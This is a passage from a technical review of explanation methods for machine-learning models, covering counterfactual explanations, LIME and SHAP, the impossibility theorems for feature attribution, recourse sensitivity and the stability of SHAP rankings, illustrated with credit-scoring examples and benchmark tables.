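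Random search makes detection even harder. Hinns and colleagues generated counterfactuals with a version of the tool DiCE that tries random changes and stops at the first success. They ran it with many random seeds, both allowing and forbidding changes to the sensitive features. In 25 of 100 paired runs, forbidding those changes led to explanations with fewer changes on average, even though the restriction should make short explanations harder to find.

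### Changes that people cannot make, or that stop working

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and the lists of reasons that US credit law requires.

- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" might mean finding a better-paid job, which resets the applicant's time in the job and may leave them below the threshold. It might also mean waiting for a raise. Time in the job then grows too, so a smaller increase would be enough.
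- The training data alone can put features on a common scale.
- The features matter only for this decision. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance would be foolish to stay put because a lender told them to lengthen their employment.
- The model is stable, monotonic (moving further in the recommended direction never hurts) and limited to two outcomes. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five. A lender also sets an interest rate, and the change that secures an expensive loan may not secure a cheap one.

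An explanation can also mislead people by leaving out a feature. An applicant whose explanation mentions only income and debt may not know that time in the job counts, and may change jobs while trying to improve the other two. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who assumes that the suggested change will still work when she is two years older. The change may no longer work by then if the model's decision boundary is complicated.

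*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) is a benchmark of how often counterfactual suggestions stop working when the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained small neural networks on four data sets, generated counterfactuals for the unfavourable predictions, and tested them on altered versions of each network. The alterations included retraining on resampled data, adding or deleting data, and changing the network's size. Averaged over eight types of alteration, counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked in 68% of cases on breast cancer data, 60% on wine ratings, 59% on diabetes data and 52% on the HELOC credit data.

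The altered models were fairly similar to the originals. Retraining on resampled data, for example, changed only 4.9% of predictions on average. But a counterfactual that changes as little as possible ends up just past the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary can invalidate it. Methods that place counterfactuals further past the boundary do much better. On the HELOC data, essentially all the counterfactuals from one such method, RobX, stayed valid, but they required changes more than twice as large.

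### Using attributions to find a change

*A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) turned LIME and SHAP into search methods called LIME-C and SHAP-C. It used data such as the films a person has watched or the words in a document, where a feature is either present or absent. Both methods take three steps.

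1. Run LIME or SHAP without limiting how many features can get a weight.
2. Rank the features that are present by how strongly they favour the prediction.
3. Remove the top feature and query the model. If the prediction stays the same, remove the next one as well, and continue until it flips.

Ramon and colleagues compared these methods with SEDC, a search procedure from 2014 by two of the same researchers, David Martens and Foster Provost. At each step, SEDC tests which removal brings the model closest to a different prediction and expands the most promising set of removals. It does not use attributions. The comparison covered 13 data sets, with a linear and a nonlinear model for each. The researchers counted an explanation as a success if it contained no more than 30 features.

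| | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions explained, linear models (average) | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Predictions explained, nonlinear models (average) | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Facebook data, nonlinear model: predictions explained | 70.3% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Facebook data, nonlinear model: median features removed | 4.5 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Facebook data, nonlinear model: median seconds | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

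For linear models, SEDC provably finds the smallest explanation, so the attributions could not improve on it. The attributions helped with some nonlinear models, where removing any single feature left the score unchanged. SEDC then picked a feature at random and sometimes reached its limit of 50 steps without finding an explanation. LIME and SHAP remove many features at once when they sample, so they can detect effects that single removals miss.

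The explanations were similar in size on most data sets. SEDC had the lowest median time, or tied for it, in 25 of the 26 comparisons, although it slowed down when a flip required many removals. On a data set in which fraud was extremely rare, SHAP-C explained only 75% of the nonlinear model's predictions, because all the SHAP weights for the rest were zero. Raising the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000 fixed this.

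LIME-C and SHAP-C can report features that are not needed to change the decision. Under the earlier scoring rule A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3, SHAP gives A3 the largest weight, so SHAP-C removes A3, then A1, then A2. The decision flips only after the last removal, so SHAP-C reports all three features, although removing A1 and A2 would have been enough. Putting each feature back in turn would show that A3 is unnecessary. Ramon and colleagues suggest using the attributions only to decide what a fuller search should try first.

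*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (Rathi, 2019) describes an earlier method that relies more heavily on attributions. To answer "why P, not Q?", it computes SHAP values for both classes, then changes only the features that count against Q, taking their new values from nearby training cases. In the loan example, it would never suggest correcting the missed payment, because that feature's SHAP value relative to the average person is 0.

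Rathi's evaluation mainly counts how many of the generated cases were not already in the data, which gives little evidence of whether they are close or useful. In the one example printed in full, about irises, the first supposed counterfactual is identical to the original flower.

Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark includes a harder test of the idea. One of its methods, ROAR, looks for a change to the input that would still flip a linear model's decision if the model's coefficients shifted in the worst possible direction, within a limit. Neural networks are not linear, so ROAR-LIME applies this procedure to a LIME surrogate. The table compares ROAR-LIME with the ordinary method of Wachter and colleagues. "Works after changes" is the percentage of all requests for which the method suggested a change that flipped the decision of the original model and, on average, those of the altered models.

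| Data set | Ordinary method: works after changes | ROAR-LIME: flips original model | ROAR-LIME: works after changes | Size of change, ordinary | Size of change, ROAR-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 67.8% | 99.7% | 94.6% | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| Diabetes | 58.6% | 97.3% | 90.8% | 0.45 | 1.31 |
| Wine quality | 60.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| HELOC | 52.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 0.44 | 0.48 |

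The HELOC result is impressive because ROAR-LIME's suggestions stayed valid much more often while requiring changes only about 10% larger. The worst-case procedure probably accounts for most of this improvement, since LIME only supplies the linear model it needs. On the wine data, more than a quarter of the suggestions failed to change even the original model's decision. A bank that uses LIME to find changes should therefore check each one against the real model, which takes a single query, before telling anyone about it.

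### Turning counterfactuals into attributions

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) use counterfactuals to test the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest, and then to compute their own feature ranking.

Their two tests ask a counterfactual generator for n different counterfactuals for each of N cases. For necessity, the generator may change only feature j:

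$$\text{Necessity}_j = \frac{\text{counterfactuals found by changing only } j}{n N}$$

For sufficiency, it may change everything except j, and they compare its success with what it achieves when it can change any feature:

$$\text{Sufficiency}_j = \frac{\text{found by changing any features} \;-\; \text{found with } j \text{ fixed}}{n N}$$

In the original loan example, with one counterfactual requested, each of the three features has a necessity of 1, because changing it alone can get the loan approved. Each has a sufficiency of 0, because changing the other two can still get the loan approved.

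Mothilal and colleagues applied these tests to 200 cases from each of three data sets, using DiCE and their own version of Wachter and colleagues' method to generate counterfactuals. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, the necessity of the three top-ranked features never exceeded 50% and was often below 30%. Changing the 17 lower-ranked features together nearly always flipped the prediction. The top features also did poorly on census income data, though not as poorly. On Lending Club loans, changing LIME's top feature almost always flipped the prediction when the researchers requested one counterfactual. This feature was usually the loan grade, which the lender assigns to indicate how likely the borrower is to repay.

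Sufficiency was close to 0 on the census and German data, and it stayed below 20% for the loan grade when DiCE generated the counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient, although necessity generally fell from the first-ranked feature to the third, as it should.

These results are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than they seem. Comparing one feature with 17 others acting together is uneven. Requesting several different counterfactuals also puts features with few possible values at a disadvantage. A yes-or-no feature can supply only one, so its necessity cannot exceed 12.5% when eight are requested. Low sufficiency is also unsurprising, since few single features could guarantee a prediction whatever the other 19 were. The low necessity on the German data is stronger evidence, because it also appeared when the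 researchers requested only one counterfactual. On that data, someone who assumed that the top-ranked feature was the one to change would usually be wrong.

Mothilal and colleagues score each feature by the fraction of generated counterfactuals in which it changes. On the Lending Club data, these scores agreed well with those of LIME and SHAP. On the German data, the correlation between the DiCE-based scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25, and it could turn negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. The two features that DiCE changed most, the number of existing credits and the number of dependants, ranked only 13th and 18th in LIME's list, not necessarily in that order.

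However, the counterfactual-based scores are not a neutral standard, because they depend on the method that generates the counterfactuals. On the German data, the scores from DiCE and from Wachter and colleagues' method agreed less with each other than the Wachter scores did with LIME and SHAP. DiCE is designed to produce varied counterfactuals, so it changes features that a search for the closest counterfactual would leave unchanged.

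Counting how often each feature changes across the minimal counterfactuals preserves some information that SHAP loses. SHAP gives features A1 and A2 a score of 0.5 each, whether a system requires both or either one is enough. Counting gives each feature 0.5 when both are required, because each appears in half of the minimal counterfactuals, and 1 when either is enough, because each appears in all of them.

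But the scores still don't show other combinations of changes. For the refused bank applicant who has two routes to approval, the minimal counterfactuals are {missed payment} and {income, history}, so every feature gets a score of 0.5. The applicant could not tell from these scores that changing the missed payment is enough on its own and raising income is not. Responsiveness scores, a later proposal, count only changes that the person could make.

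### Whether the attribution is part of the answer

In LIME-C and SHAP-C, the attribution only speeds up the search. Once querying the model confirms that removing a set of features flips the prediction, that set is the whole answer, and the user can discard the weights. Ramon and colleagues' comparison with a random search supports this interpretation. On data from a dating site, random removals also flipped the nonlinear model's predictions, but they took a median of 22 features, compared with 3 when the attribution ranking guided the search.

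Other hybrids find the counterfactual first and then compute the attribution, as Counterfactual SHAP does with its neighbours from the other class. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, alter a picture until the classifier changes its prediction, then score how much each describable attribute changed. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2026), in *GradCFA*, search for varied and realistic counterfactuals and report each feature's influence in producing them.

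*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the change in output between an input and its counterfactual. At the bank that multiplies income by history and requires a score of 10, an applicant with 2 for each could qualify by raising income to 4 and history to 2.5. Raising income alone adds 4 points, raising history alone adds 1, and the last point requires both. Ordinary Shapley values would add half of that point to each feature's total. Aumann-SHAP keeps such joint effects separate and divides them according to how the output changes between the two inputs. This shows the applicant which change raises the score more, but the two targets come from the counterfactual.

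The best argument for giving people both attributions and counterfactuals is that they want to know more than one thing. *GFGE* (2026), an overview of explanation methods, describes a recommender system that answers "why A?" with the features behind its choice of item A, and then "why not B?" with the changes that would have led to item B.

Barocas and colleagues draw a similar distinction for credit. Applicants who are given the reasons for a refusal learn what counted against them, which they may deserve to know even if they can do nothing about it. A counterfactual shows them how to succeed next time, but may omit that the decision rested largely on something they can't change, such as race. In the loan example, "one missed payment fewer" fully answers "why was I not approved?", but leaves out that income and history each put the applicant 4 points below the average person. An applicant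 who gets the missed payment corrected will score exactly 8, and would fail again if the bank raised its threshold even slightly.

An attribution can supply that background if the lender states the baseline, but it won't make a suggested change feasible or keep that change valid after the model is retrained. Lenders also have a reason to resist disclosing more. Barocas and colleagues warn that offering applicants many counterfactuals, or a tool for exploring them, could reveal enough to reconstruct the model.

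## Whether an attribution shows what would happen if an input changed

An applicant who sees a SHAP value of −4 for income and decides to earn more is using the attribution to predict how the score would change. Sarpong and Commey list a blunt version of this reading that has appeared in published papers, which is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's attribution. In the loan example, one more unit of income would then lower the score by 4, but it actually raises the score by 2.

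The applicant can correct this mistake if the model is linear and the lender states the baseline. Dividing income's SHAP value, −4, by the applicant's distance from the average income, 3 − 5, gives the model's weight of 2. This method fails for missed payments, because the SHAP value and the distance are both 0. It also fails for most models in use, because they are not linear.

### The height of a curve and its slope

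In the one-feature model from Kumar and colleagues, which has a score of 2 − (x − 1)², someone at x = 1 has a SHAP value of +2, although raising x would lower the score. The SHAP value measures how far the curve is above its average at that point, but the person needs the curve's slope to know what a change would do.

Cases like this example are not rare in its population, where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If everyone took a positive SHAP value to mean that raising x would raise their score, and a negative one to mean that raising x would lower it, they would be wrong about small changes 49% of the time. They could also consider whether their x is above or below average, so that someone with a low x and a negative value would conclude that x is too low. They would still be wrong 31% of the time.

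The size of an attribution can mislead too. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together independent features that each average 0. Every feature then gets an equal share of the output. If one feature is 1 and the other is 10, the output is 10 and each gets 5. But adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by 10, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 1.

The sign of a SHAP value can depend on who else is in the data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² and a person whose x₂ is 4, so the output falls at a rate of 8 per unit of x₂. The SHAP value of x₂ is the population's average of x₂² minus this person's 16. It is negative if that average is 9 and positive if it is 25, although the model and the person are the same in both cases.

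### Two models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour

These examples involve particular formulas, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that in general no way of interpreting SHAP's numbers can avoid such errors. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties.

- Completeness, another name for Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy: the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline's average output.
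- Linearity: attributions add up when models do. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets credit only for its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The proof applies to the common version of SHAP, which fills in absent features from a baseline.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model to behave one way inside that range and almost any way outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

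An example shows why this is enough. A lender's model has income as its only feature, and the baseline is one person with an income of 10. An applicant with an income of 3 wants to know what would happen if their income were anywhere between 2 and 4. The lender might be using either of these two models.

| Income | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 (the applicant) | 3 | 3 |
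| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 (the baseline) | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP value of the applicant's income | −4 | −4 |

A raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B, but the SHAP value is −4 for both because it depends only on the scores at 3 and 10. Integrated Gradients would also give −4, since completeness requires the only feature to account for the whole difference between those scores. If both models gave the baseline person a score of 0 instead of 7, the attribution would be +3 for both. Any attribution is therefore compatible with a raise either helping or hurting the applicant.

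Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about the model, such as "would a slightly higher income raise my score?", and some rule for turning the attribution into an answer. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the probability that it answers no when the truth is no. Each is taken for the model in the class on which the rule does worst. The theorem is that for any rule,

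$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user can do no better with the attribution than by ignoring it and answering yes with probability p, which gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p.

The proof takes a pair of models like A and B, one for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no, and alters them outside the range in question until their attributions match. Any rule based on the attributions then has the same input for both models, so it answers yes with the same probability, q. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

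The problem arises even without interactions between features, which SHAP has to average over. The models that Bilodeau and colleagues build for the proof are additive, with a separate function for each feature. SHAP is usually considered most trustworthy on models of this kind.

### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst models in a class, but nobody designed the bank's model to defeat SHAP, and a trained model might be much better behaved. For example, a user who knows that the score always rises with income can rule out model B without consulting any explanation.

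For less extreme cases, Bilodeau and colleagues consider models drawn at random from a simple class of polynomials and prove that the sign of the attribution misleads the user between 25% and 50% of the time. The calculation in their proof gives a lower limit closer to 29%. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the sign may carry some information in this class, but an applicant who acts on it would still change the input in the wrong direction in more than a quarter of cases.

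The other evidence comes from neural networks, ten trained on each of five tabular and three image data sets. The researchers used 20 test inputs and two tasks. One task was recourse, which means finding out whether changing a feature would improve the output for the user. The other was detecting whether a network relies on spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no real bearing on it. The methods were SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input.

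SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. Twenty inputs is a small sample, but the retraining makes it less likely that the failures came from one unusual network. These results suggest that the theorem matters beyond contrived models, but they don't establish how often SHAP would mislead applicants about a particular bank's model.

### Why a local slope can fail too

The plain gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, which seems to be what the applicant wants to know. It distinguishes the two models in the table, with a slope of +1 for model A and −1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can show the effect of sufficiently small changes even where SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot. But it is hard to know how small a change has to be, because a slope measured at an income of 3 may have reversed by 3.1.

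The theorem also does not cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients are not complete and linear in the required sense, but LIME can still be wrong about what happens when an input changes. On Kumar and colleagues' curve at x = 1, the true slope is 0 and any increase in x lowers the score. The simple version of LIME without bins, with copies drawn from the same normal distribution as the data, fits a positive slope there. The slope depends on σ, which sets how quickly the influence of distant copies fades, and is about +0.67 when σ is 1 and about +0.01 when σ is 0.1.

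The narrow version is nearly right, but the wide one gives the same wrong answer as a misreading of the SHAP value. Most copies come from the rising part of the curve, and the wide version gives them enough weight to tilt the line upwards. An applicant who receives only the coefficient can't tell which version the lender used. A good fit on nearby copies would be some reassurance, but only about changes roughly as small as the ones in those copies.

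Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the problem to many more methods. They start with what the recipient already knows, namely the general class of the model and its prediction for one input. Many models fit that description. The explanation then rules some of them out, and the researchers call it informative if this restricts what the model could predict for other inputs:

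$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

F_predict contains all models in the class that make the same prediction for the applicant, and F_explain contains those that also produce the same explanation. S is a random sample of other inputs. The condition is that, for some samples, the models in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of predictions on S than the models in F_predict.

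This is an easy test, but several popular methods fail it when the class of models is complex. Gradients fail even for functions that are almost straight lines, because tiny ripples can give the slope at any one point almost any value while barely changing the predictions. Gradients become informative only if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change.

SHAP fails for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put any finite number of other people into tiny leaves that contain no such inputs, then give those people any predictions without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Collecting explanations for any finite number of other people doesn't help.

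The result has limited direct relevance to lending because it assumes that features are continuous, so that two people almost never share an exact value. Real applicants often share values, because many features are categories or small counts, such as the number of missed payments. The proof as written does not cover such data.

Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, but the proof relies on samples large enough to use up all the leaves of the tree. Lenders do limit the depth of their trees. Even so, a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 3, for example, is equivalent to a single tree of depth 150 at most, and a tree of depth 150 could require around 10⁴⁵ inputs. An explanation can therefore be informative in this sense and still not help an applicant in practice.

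Counterfactual explanations also have limits. An explanation that gives just any input with a different outcome shows the model's output only at that point, and a complex model could behave in any way around it. If the input is provably the closest one with a different outcome, the explanation also guarantees that no smaller change would have altered the outcome, which is informative even for complex models. Günther and colleagues point out that practical search methods don't provide this guarantee. Even without it, a counterfactual gives a refused applicant something an attribution doesn't, which is a specific change that would have led to acceptance.

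Günther and colleagues still consider attributions good enough for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong inference does little harm. In high-stakes settings, they want explanations to include information about the model's complexity. For instance, a lender could guarantee that the score never falls as income rises, which would help the applicant more than a precise SHAP value for income.

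### Applicants between two routes to approval

Since the trouble with SHAP is that it doesn't aim at approval, one could design an attribution that does. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show that this creates a different problem. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever a good enough outcome is within a person's reach, the attribution points towards one. In symbols,

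$$\varphi_f(x) = \alpha\,(y - x), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

where x is the person's current input and y is some input that they can reach and that gives them what they want. The definition is generous. It accepts any successful direction and ignores the attribution's length, and if the person has no way to succeed, the attribution can be anything.

It also seems reasonable for similar applicants to get similar explanations, so the attribution should vary continuously with the input. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some continuous models no attribution can have both properties.

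Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least 5 or a history of at least 5. An applicant has 3 of each and can move a total distance of at most 2.5, measured in a straight line. Raising either income or history by 2 would be enough. Someone with a little more income and less history should be advised to raise income, and someone with the reverse should be advised to raise history. If the advice changes gradually between these two people, some applicant between them will be advised to raise both. But an applicant who starts with 3 of each and splits the 2.5 equally reaches only about 4.8 on both features, so the bank refuses again.

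The proof uses the same idea with one feature. The score is x², and a person wants to raise it by 1 by changing x by at most 2. Anyone below −0.75 has to decrease x, anyone above 0.75 has to increase it, and anyone in between can do either. A continuous attribution must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, so it equals 0 somewhere in between. At that point it gives no direction, although either would work.

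SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function, so it fails at exactly 0. Integrated Gradients can fail over a much wider range. For the bell-shaped function e^(−x²) with 0 as the baseline, its attribution is the output minus 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. From a point far to the right, lowering the output requires moving further right, but the attribution points left.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a website that checks profile pictures. The program accepts a picture if the average brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. Darkening the background would have fixed one rejected picture, but LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave every pixel the same value. A user who followed any of them would brighten or darken the whole picture equally, which doesn't change the contrast, so the picture would still be rejected.

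Counterfactual explanations are recourse sensitive by design, so on such models they are not continuous. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a person at the centre of a circle who needs to get outside it. Every direction is equally good, and whichever one the explanation picks, someone standing slightly to the other side will get the opposite advice. They argue that recourse should take priority over continuity when the two conflict. That seems right for a why-not question, though two nearly identical applicants who compare their letters may reasonably wonder why the advice differs.

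Some simple models avoid the conflict. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for a continuous model, the closest counterfactual varies continuously if the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. A linear score with a threshold has this property, as does a rule that requires both a high income and a long history, but the "either" rule does not. They warn that adding a squared term to a linear model can bring the conflict back, and they expect it in most decision trees and neural networks.

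The bank can also avoid this problem by giving more than one answer. If it tells the applicant that either 2 more units of income or 2 more of history would be enough, the explanation no longer has to jump from one option to the other. Someone slightly closer to qualifying through income could get the same two options with slightly different amounts. One number per feature can't represent this set of alternative changes.

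### Asking the model directly

All these limits apply to someone who has an explanation but cannot run the model again. Anyone who can run it can simply change the input and look at the output. For example, one query would show whether an income of 4 would have been enough.

Answering a question about a whole range of changes takes more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random queries the user needs for a given level of reliability, which is about 20,000 in one of their examples. Finding a single change that would secure approval can take far fewer. If at least 1% of the permitted changes would secure it, about 300 random tries have a 95% chance of finding one. SHAP also has to query the model many times, and Ramon and colleagues needed 7,000 samples per explanation on their fraud data, so the number of queries is seldom a good reason to prefer an attribution.

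Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, score each feature by querying the model directly. They object that SHAP and LIME can produce "reasons without recourse", features that count heavily in the prediction but that the person can't change, or whose change wouldn't help. Their responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to one feature that would produce the desired outcome. To compute it, someone lists the values the person could reach, for example by ruling out any reduction in age, and the method queries the model at each one.

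In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor gets a refusal.

| Feature | Values the person can reach | Values that lead to approval | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 2, 1 or 0 | 2 or 0 | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Age | None | None | 0 |

The zero for age in this table means that no available change to age alone would help, whereas a SHAP value of 0 has no such clear meaning. The score of 2/3 is less helpful because it doesn't show which changes would work. Paying off one loan or all three leads to approval, but paying off two leads to another refusal. The list of outcomes, which the method has already computed, is more useful to this person.

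Responsiveness scores also consider one feature at a time. The earlier rule approves anyone who has no missed payments, or who has both a high income and a long history. Under that rule, an applicant who can't erase a missed payment would get 0 for every feature, and so would someone whom the bank would refuse whatever they did. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and suggest investigating such cases and warning people who need to change several features together.

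Vo and colleagues reach a similar preference for specific changes by asking when an explanation can leave people worse off. Their main example is car insurance, where customers may pay for changes that promise a lower premium. Suppose a customer gets a simplified model, such as a LIME surrogate, and picks whichever change looks most worthwhile under it. Write g for the insurer's real model, f for the simplified one and x₀ for the customer's current features. To rule out harm whatever the changes cost, f must satisfy

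$$f(x_0) - f(x) \le g(x_0) - g(x)$$

for every x that would really lower the premium. In other words, the simplified model must never exaggerate a saving. If it suggests that a tracking device would save €100 a year when the real saving is €40, a customer who pays €70 a year for the device loses €30. LIME and SHAP have no safeguard against this kind of exaggeration.

As a remedy, Vo and colleagues propose recommending a specific change and stating the premium that the real model would then calculate. The customer can decide whether the saving justifies the change. This protects customers only if they either follow the recommendation exactly or do nothing. Someone who is advised to drive 5,000 fewer kilometres and responds by driving 2,000 fewer is again guessing at the model's output.

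Direct querying also has limits. Applicants depend on the lender to run the queries or provide a tool for running them. A query shows only how the model responds to a different application, which may not match the one the person later submits. Cheon and colleagues let the user specify some links between features, so that adding five years of account history also adds five years to the person's age. Other consequences, such as how a second job affects someone's health or spending, are outside the model. Sarpong and Commey point out that predicting them takes a separate causal model of the world.

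## Whether the rankings are stable and faithful to the model

A refused applicant who can't query the model has to assume that the bank would get the same list of reasons if it ran the explanation again (stability), and that the list describes what the model computed (faithfulness). *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME variants, treats these as separate problems. A method that always ranked the features alphabetically would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the model.

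A ranking can change because someone reran the same method, because the bank retrained the model, or because the bank switched to another method. A change after a rerun is plainly a defect, since neither the model nor the applicant has changed. A retrained model may really weigh the features differently, and then the explanation ought to change. Two methods may disagree because they answer different questions. (Explanations can also differ between two nearly identical applicants, but Fokkema and colleagues' theorem shows that this is sometimes the price of recourse.)

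### Running SHAP again on the same refusal

Kernel SHAP normally draws a random sample of rows as its background, and if there are too many sets of features to try them all, it samples those too. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much the explanations vary as a result. They used separate random seeds for training the model and drawing the background. Changing only the background seed shows how much explanations of a single trained model differ from run to run, and changing only the training seed shows the effect of retraining.

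The researchers used four data sets and five types of model. They explained every case five times, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. Each run used 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP's own tutorials.

The results were especially bad for one applicant in the German credit data. A neural network gave this person a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, and the five runs produced the following SHAP values.

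| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in which it was in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
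| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

Two of the runs had no top-three feature in common. One run's top three were the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, and the other's were savings, the checking account and credit history. The first list might lead an applicant to ask for a smaller loan, and the second might lead them to start saving. But this is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

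Hwang and colleagues compared each pair of runs in three ways. The straight-line distance between the two lists of SHAP values measures changes in size. Rank-biased overlap compares the whole order. The third measure, the Jaccard distance, compares the two sets of top-three features, T and T′:

$$1 - \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|}$$

The distance between two sets of top-three features is 0 if the sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. For each measure, the researchers simulated random explanations to set a threshold, then counted the pairs that exceeded it. The threshold for the top three is below 0.5, so a pair exceeds it if even one feature differs.

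The explanations looked stable when measured by straight-line distance, and the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% on every data set. The rankings looked less stable. The table gives results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with randomly drawn backgrounds. Give Me Some Credit is a set of borrower records from a public competition.

| Data set | Training rows | Pairs of runs with different top features | Cases where the five runs did not all share a top feature | Pairs with a different top three |
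|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 790 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 313 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

The feature with the largest average attribution across the five runs ranked first in about 96 to 97% of individual runs on the two smaller data sets, but in only 70.2% on Give Me Some Credit. The 42.9% figure therefore describes one credit data set and one neural model, and is not a general error rate for SHAP. But it shows that a lender could follow the tutorials and still give a main reason that would often change in another run.

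### Why small changes reorder the list

The original loan example shows how a ranking can change when the values barely do. Income and history tied at −4 because the average person had an income of 5 and a history of 6. Suppose one random background averages 5.1 for income and 5.9 for history. Income then gets 2 × (3 − 5.1) = −4.2 and history gets 2 − 5.9 = −3.9. If the next background averages 4.9 and 6.1, income gets −3.8 and history gets −4.1. Neither value has moved by more than 0.4, but the main reason for the refusal has changed from income to history.

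Each rerun compares the applicant with a different hundred people, so the contrastive question changes slightly. The apparent random error therefore comes partly from changes in the foil that nobody chose.

The poor results on Give Me Some Credit are probably due in part to features having attributions of similar size. Only 6.7% of its borrowers became seriously delinquent, so most predictions are low and leave little to divide among the features. Hwang and colleagues find the pattern consistent with this explanation but do not claim to have proved it. Explanations on this data set could also vary more for near-certain predictions than for borderline ones, so high confidence in a prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation.

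The size of the data set may matter too. A background of 100 rows is almost a third of the diabetes training set, so two random backgrounds share about 32 rows on average, while two from the much larger Give Me Some Credit data set will usually share none.

The study did not fully control the sampling of feature sets, so some of the variation may come from that sampling. This is a concern for the German credit data, where 16 features make 65,536 possible sets and the study allowed at most 1,024. Give Me Some Credit has ten features and therefore exactly 1,024 sets, which is within the limit, so its variation probably comes from the background.

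Rankings appear much more stable across reruns when the background data stays the same. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, reran Kernel SHAP on 120 people from a census data set, apparently with the same 40 background rows each time. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997. This does not contradict the other study, because fixing the background makes the output repeatable, but a different 40 rows might have produced a different ranking that was equally repeatable.

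### A stable background that gives different answers

K-means clustering is a common way to avoid random backgrounds. It groups the training rows into, say, 100 clusters and uses one representative for each, weighted by cluster size. The representatives hardly change between runs, so neither do the explanations.

But a model's output for a representative can differ from its average output for the people in the cluster. Suppose three people have incomes of 3, 4 and 8, and a model outputs 1 for incomes of at least 6 and 0 otherwise. Its average output for the three is 1/3. Their mean income is 5, which the method rounds to the nearest income in the data, 4, for which the model outputs 0. Compressing the background has therefore changed the value function, and so the quantity SHAP estimates.

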